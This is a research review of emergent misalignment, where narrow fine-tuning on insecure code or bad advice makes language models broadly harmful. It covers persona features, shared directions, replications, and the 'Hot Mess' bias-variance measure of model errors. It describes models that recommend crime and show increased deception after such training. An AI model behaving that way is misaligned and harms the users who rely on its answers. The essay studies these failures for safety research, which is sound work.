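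One control group of models learned from secure code, and another learned from the same insecure code with a request that presented it as teaching material. Neither group became broadly misaligned, so the insecure code alone cannot explain the effect.

A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a minimum that excludes gibberish. Nadaf reports that 20 percent of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6 percent on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance.

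These results could still have been unrelated failures. Safety training may teach a model many separate habits, such as refusing to help with fraud and not insulting people. If fine-tuning weakened each habit slightly, the model would fail on many subjects and might seem to have acquired a bad character. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues for an explanation of this kind, in which narrow fine-tuning erodes safety training.

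Nadaf contrasts two explanations. In the *accumulation* account, training changes whatever directions help with the narrow task, and some of these happen to affect other behaviour. In the *inference* account, bad examples are evidence about the sort of author who would write them. The model adjusts its representation of that author, which it uses for every subject.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

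In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. All eight datasets caused broad misalignment, whereas correct advice did not. The misalignment was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. This counts against erosion of safety training as the main explanation, because that version had little such training to erode.

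They then searched for a cause in four steps:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, which gave them 2.1 million features.
2. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions and picked 1,000 features whose average activation had risen.
3. They added each feature's direction to the original model and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90 percent of answers coherent.
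4. They subtracted those ten directions from the fine-tuned models.

The most effective feature activates on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in models fine-tuned on different subjects. The rise in its activation also separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. The feature was already more active when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, although the misalignment score was still zero.

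As with other steering results, this doesn't prove that the feature was the original cause, because pushing a model away from a villainous character might improve its answers regardless of what made them harmful.

The evidence also points to several related features. Adding the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of crime but not factual errors, while adding a feature for satire did increase factual errors. Different training data activated different mixtures of the ten features, and no fine-tuned model behaved exactly like the original model with a single feature added. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports a similar mixture in other models. Features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, while those for refusal and empathetic language became less active. Most of the features with the largest changes had no apparent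 connection with alignment.

### Directions shared between models

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for a shared cause without an autoencoder. They subtracted a misaligned model's average activation on harmless answers from its average on harmful ones. According to Wang and colleagues, adding the resulting direction to the original model made it misaligned. Ablating it made many misaligned models more aligned, including models other than the one it came from. The directions found in separate models were also similar, with cosines mostly above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Turner and colleagues also produced models with 14 billion parameters that gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time while remaining 99 percent coherent, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation for the misalignment.

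A direction found after fine-tuning might have been created by it, so Nadaf looked for the direction in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the model on the same answers twice, changing only whether the instruction described the speaker as reckless or careful. Any difference in activations therefore had to come from that description. The differences in four fields, including medicine and code, lay along substantially overlapping sets of directions.

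Nadaf then removed these directions from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning, and in another experiment added them to the original model.

| Condition | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning with random directions removed | 27.5% |
| Fine-tuning with the persona directions removed | 0.0% |
| No fine-tuning, persona directions added strongly | 45.4% |

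The third result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model also failed to learn the bad advice it was trained on, so it had no narrow lesson to generalise. When Nadaf removed the directions only after ordinary fine-tuning, misalignment fell by 36 percent. Something other than these directions may cause the remaining misalignment, or removing them late may be less effective.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked whether separately fine-tuned models also use the same components. They fine-tuned three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. In each version, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the original model's activations towards the misalignment direction. The same three heads were in the top five every time. If the rankings were unrelated, the expected number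 of heads in all three top fives would be about 0.001.

They then replaced the outputs of each version's top five heads with those of the original model. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads in the same layers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Finance | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Extreme sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

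Swapping the three shared heads' outputs between versions mostly preserved their effect on the model's preference for harmful answers. The experiments were small, with nine test questions. The researchers also derived all three directions from the medical version's answers, which could make the versions look more alike than they are.

### Where the shared direction fails

The three versions all learned from bad advice, whereas the original discovery involved code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of data in Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct. The average cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code.

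Two directions can share a component even if their cosine is low. If each combines a shared part of length 1 with a private part of length 2, and all these parts are at right angles, the cosine is only 1/5. But ablating one direction should then remove some of the shared part and reduce misalignment in the other model. In the model trained on medical advice, however, ablating the insecure-code direction raised misaligned answers from 4.48 to 15.28 percent, while ablating the model's own direction reduced them to 1.30 percent. The reported comparison has no random direction, so part of the increase might occur whichever direction is ablated.

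This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that one feature influenced models trained on both code and advice, but the base models and methods differed. An average difference captures everything that distinguishes two sets of answers, including subject and style, whereas Wang and colleagues selected features for their effect on behaviour. Running both methods on one model would help show whether the base model or the method accounts for the apparent conflict.

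The format of the training data also has a large effect. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by 52.5 percent on average. They also predicted which questions would get harmful answers by measuring how far each question's activation in the original model was from the average activation of the training prompts. The greater the distance, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. Grouping similar questions and choosing the best layer both make this correlation stronger than it would be for single questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, similarly predicted alignment scores from activations recorded before fine-tuning.

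Li and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that the model adopts an evil persona. Models that they had only instructed to be evil showed almost no relationship with distance on average, but the correlations ranged from −0.66 in one model to 0.69 in another. A model might also represent a harmful persona and use it more readily on questions that resemble its training data. The result is therefore good evidence against a complete change of character, but weaker evidence against shared persona features.

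### Replications and rival explanations

Some findings have not replicated well. Nadaf trained models on Betley and colleagues' two code datasets and found that 1.8 to 5.2 percent of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent after training on the educational version. The comparison with the educational control, which had made the original result striking, therefore did not distinguish the two groups in this model. Nadaf found a small difference in the expected direction in the first training step, but no corresponding difference in the final answers.

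*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but cast doubt on how easily models recover from it. Wang and colleagues had nearly eliminated misalignment with 120 examples of secure code. Rao and colleagues at first saw a similar recovery after 40 examples of safe financial advice, and the model then resisted attempts to make it misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. They also found no consistent link between misalignment and the sudden turn in the fine-tuned parameters that Turner and colleagues had reported.

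*Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three remedies for misalignment: mixing in harmless data, fine-tuning on good answers afterwards, and *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour unsurprising. After each one, models could show no misalignment on the standard tests but still show it on prompts with particular features. A low misalignment score after such a remedy is therefore poor evidence that the internal cause has gone.

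A single score can also combine different changes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight kinds of behaviour in eight models and found no clear relationship between overall susceptibility and model size. Deception increased in every model, even in Gemma-4-31B, whose average change across behaviours was small. According to the paper, a loss of ability can lower a model's scores even if its inclinations haven't changed.

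*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep personas distinct. In its experiments, misaligned models gave more extreme answers when playing a character and answered repeated questions less consistently. In one large model, activations for different characters also spanned fewer dimensions. Such damage would also be a common cause, but a different one from strengthening a single bad character. Both changes could happen together.

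Using an artificial dataset, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment spread further between subjects on tasks the original model had learned well. The comparison included only six tasks. The paper suggests that the model may use the same computation for a well-learned task in every subject, so that changing it in one subject changes it in all of them.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

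Emergent misalignment starts with training on bad examples. Models also make mistakes that nobody has trained into them, and these may be less systematic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether a model tends to make the same mistake each time or different ones. They put each question to a model at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

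Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much individual answers differ from the average. The measure called *error-incoherence* is the total variance across all questions divided by the total error.

Suppose a question has four options and A is right. Each answer is a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. Squaring and adding the differences gives these results for three imaginary models:

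| Model | Share of answers A, B, C, D | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually B | 10%, 90%, 0%, 0% | 1.8 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 10% |
| Scattered | 10%, 30%, 30%, 30% | 1.8 | 1.08 | 0.72 | 40% |
| Usually right | 90%, 10%, 0%, 0% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The first two models are wrong equally often, but one of them consistently makes the same mistake. Hägele and colleagues mainly used a logarithmic version and report that the squared version gave similar results.

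Their tests covered science questions, general knowledge, software repair and questions about AI safety, and used models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions also lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer answers were still more incoherent, although accuracy was similar in both groups.

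The effect of model size on incoherence depended on how hard the questions were. In tests of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, larger models were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to be more incoherent, though this trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions, but on hard questions their bias fell faster than their variance. Bias also fell faster than variance in small transformers trained to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the minimum of a function.

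A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in most of the models. Averaging several answers had a more predictable effect, because it divides the variance by the number of answers and leaves the bias unchanged. Averaging ten answers reduces the variance of the "usually right" model in the table from 0.18 to 0.018, but the "usually B" model stays almost as wrong as before.

### What error-incoherence measures

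The table also shows the main objection, which is that the model that is usually right has the highest error-incoherence, although it gives correct answers most consistently. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point with the example of a model that has a tiny bias and a small variance. The measure would rate that model as highly incoherent and a rock as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the "Hot Mess" paper, replied to a critic that the overall error rate and the share of error due to variance are separate questions. That is correct, but it means that a high share alone is little evidence of how reliably a model can pursue a goal.

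*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found a more technical problem with the logarithmic version. When each answer is a single choice, the measure behaves approximately as if

error-incoherence = (1 − share of the most common answer) ÷ (1 − share of the right answer)

If the most common answer is right, the two shares are equal and the result is 100 percent, whether the model gets one answer in ten wrong or one in a thousand. The paper suggests simpler alternatives, such as how often an answer differs from the model's most common one. For the "usually right" model, that measure is 10 percent.

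Other critics question the interpretation of the results. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiment on reasoning length doesn't establish the paper's conclusion. Comparing attempts at the same question partly answers this objection, but whatever makes a model uncertain on one attempt could also make it reason for longer. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the paper's measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

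In a summary of their work, Hägele and colleagues wrote that failures become "increasingly dominated by incoherence rather than systematic misalignment". They qualify this in the paper itself. If the training objective is wrong to begin with, they expect bias to dominate as models improve, because a better model will follow the wrong objective more exactly.

Variance in a model's answers also doesn't show that the errors lack a common cause. Suppose a misaligned model has a 20 percent chance of giving a harmful answer to each question. If a harmful answer counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0, the bias is 0.2, so the bias² is 0.04, and the variance is 0.16. Error-incoherence, the variance's share of the total, is 80 percent, even if one internal direction raises the probability of harm on every question. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a single cause can produce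 a harmful answer on one attempt and a harmless one on the next.

### Which behaviours have a common cause

The strongest evidence for a common cause comes from misalignment after fine-tuning on bad advice. Intervening on shared directions changes harmful answers across many subjects, and in one small model the same few heads contribute after three different kinds of training. Misalignment from insecure code is less settled because a shared feature worked in GPT-4o but a direction did not transfer in Olmo. A useful test would be to find a direction using only models trained on bad advice, then ablate it in models trained on insecure code, across several base models and training seeds. If this reduced harmful answers of every kind, and ablating random directions with a similar share of the activations did not, that would suggest the two kinds of misalignment share a cause. If each kind of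 harmful answer required its own direction, emergent misalignment would look more like a collection of separate failures.

Wang and colleagues also found a case that looks more like general damage. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written text, some models began to give misaligned answers but became incoherent at the same time. Datasets with harmful content produced only slightly more misalignment than their harmless counterparts. At checkpoints where no more than 5 percent of answers were incoherent, misalignment was below 1 percent.

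Hägele and colleagues measured inconsistent errors in models' outputs, but those errors could still have a common internal cause. To look for one, researchers could compare activations from right and wrong attempts at the same question and patch them from one attempt into the other. If an activation direction found on some questions could also correct or cause errors on new ones, those errors would have a shared cause. If every question needed a different patch, that would suggest the errors are unrelated.
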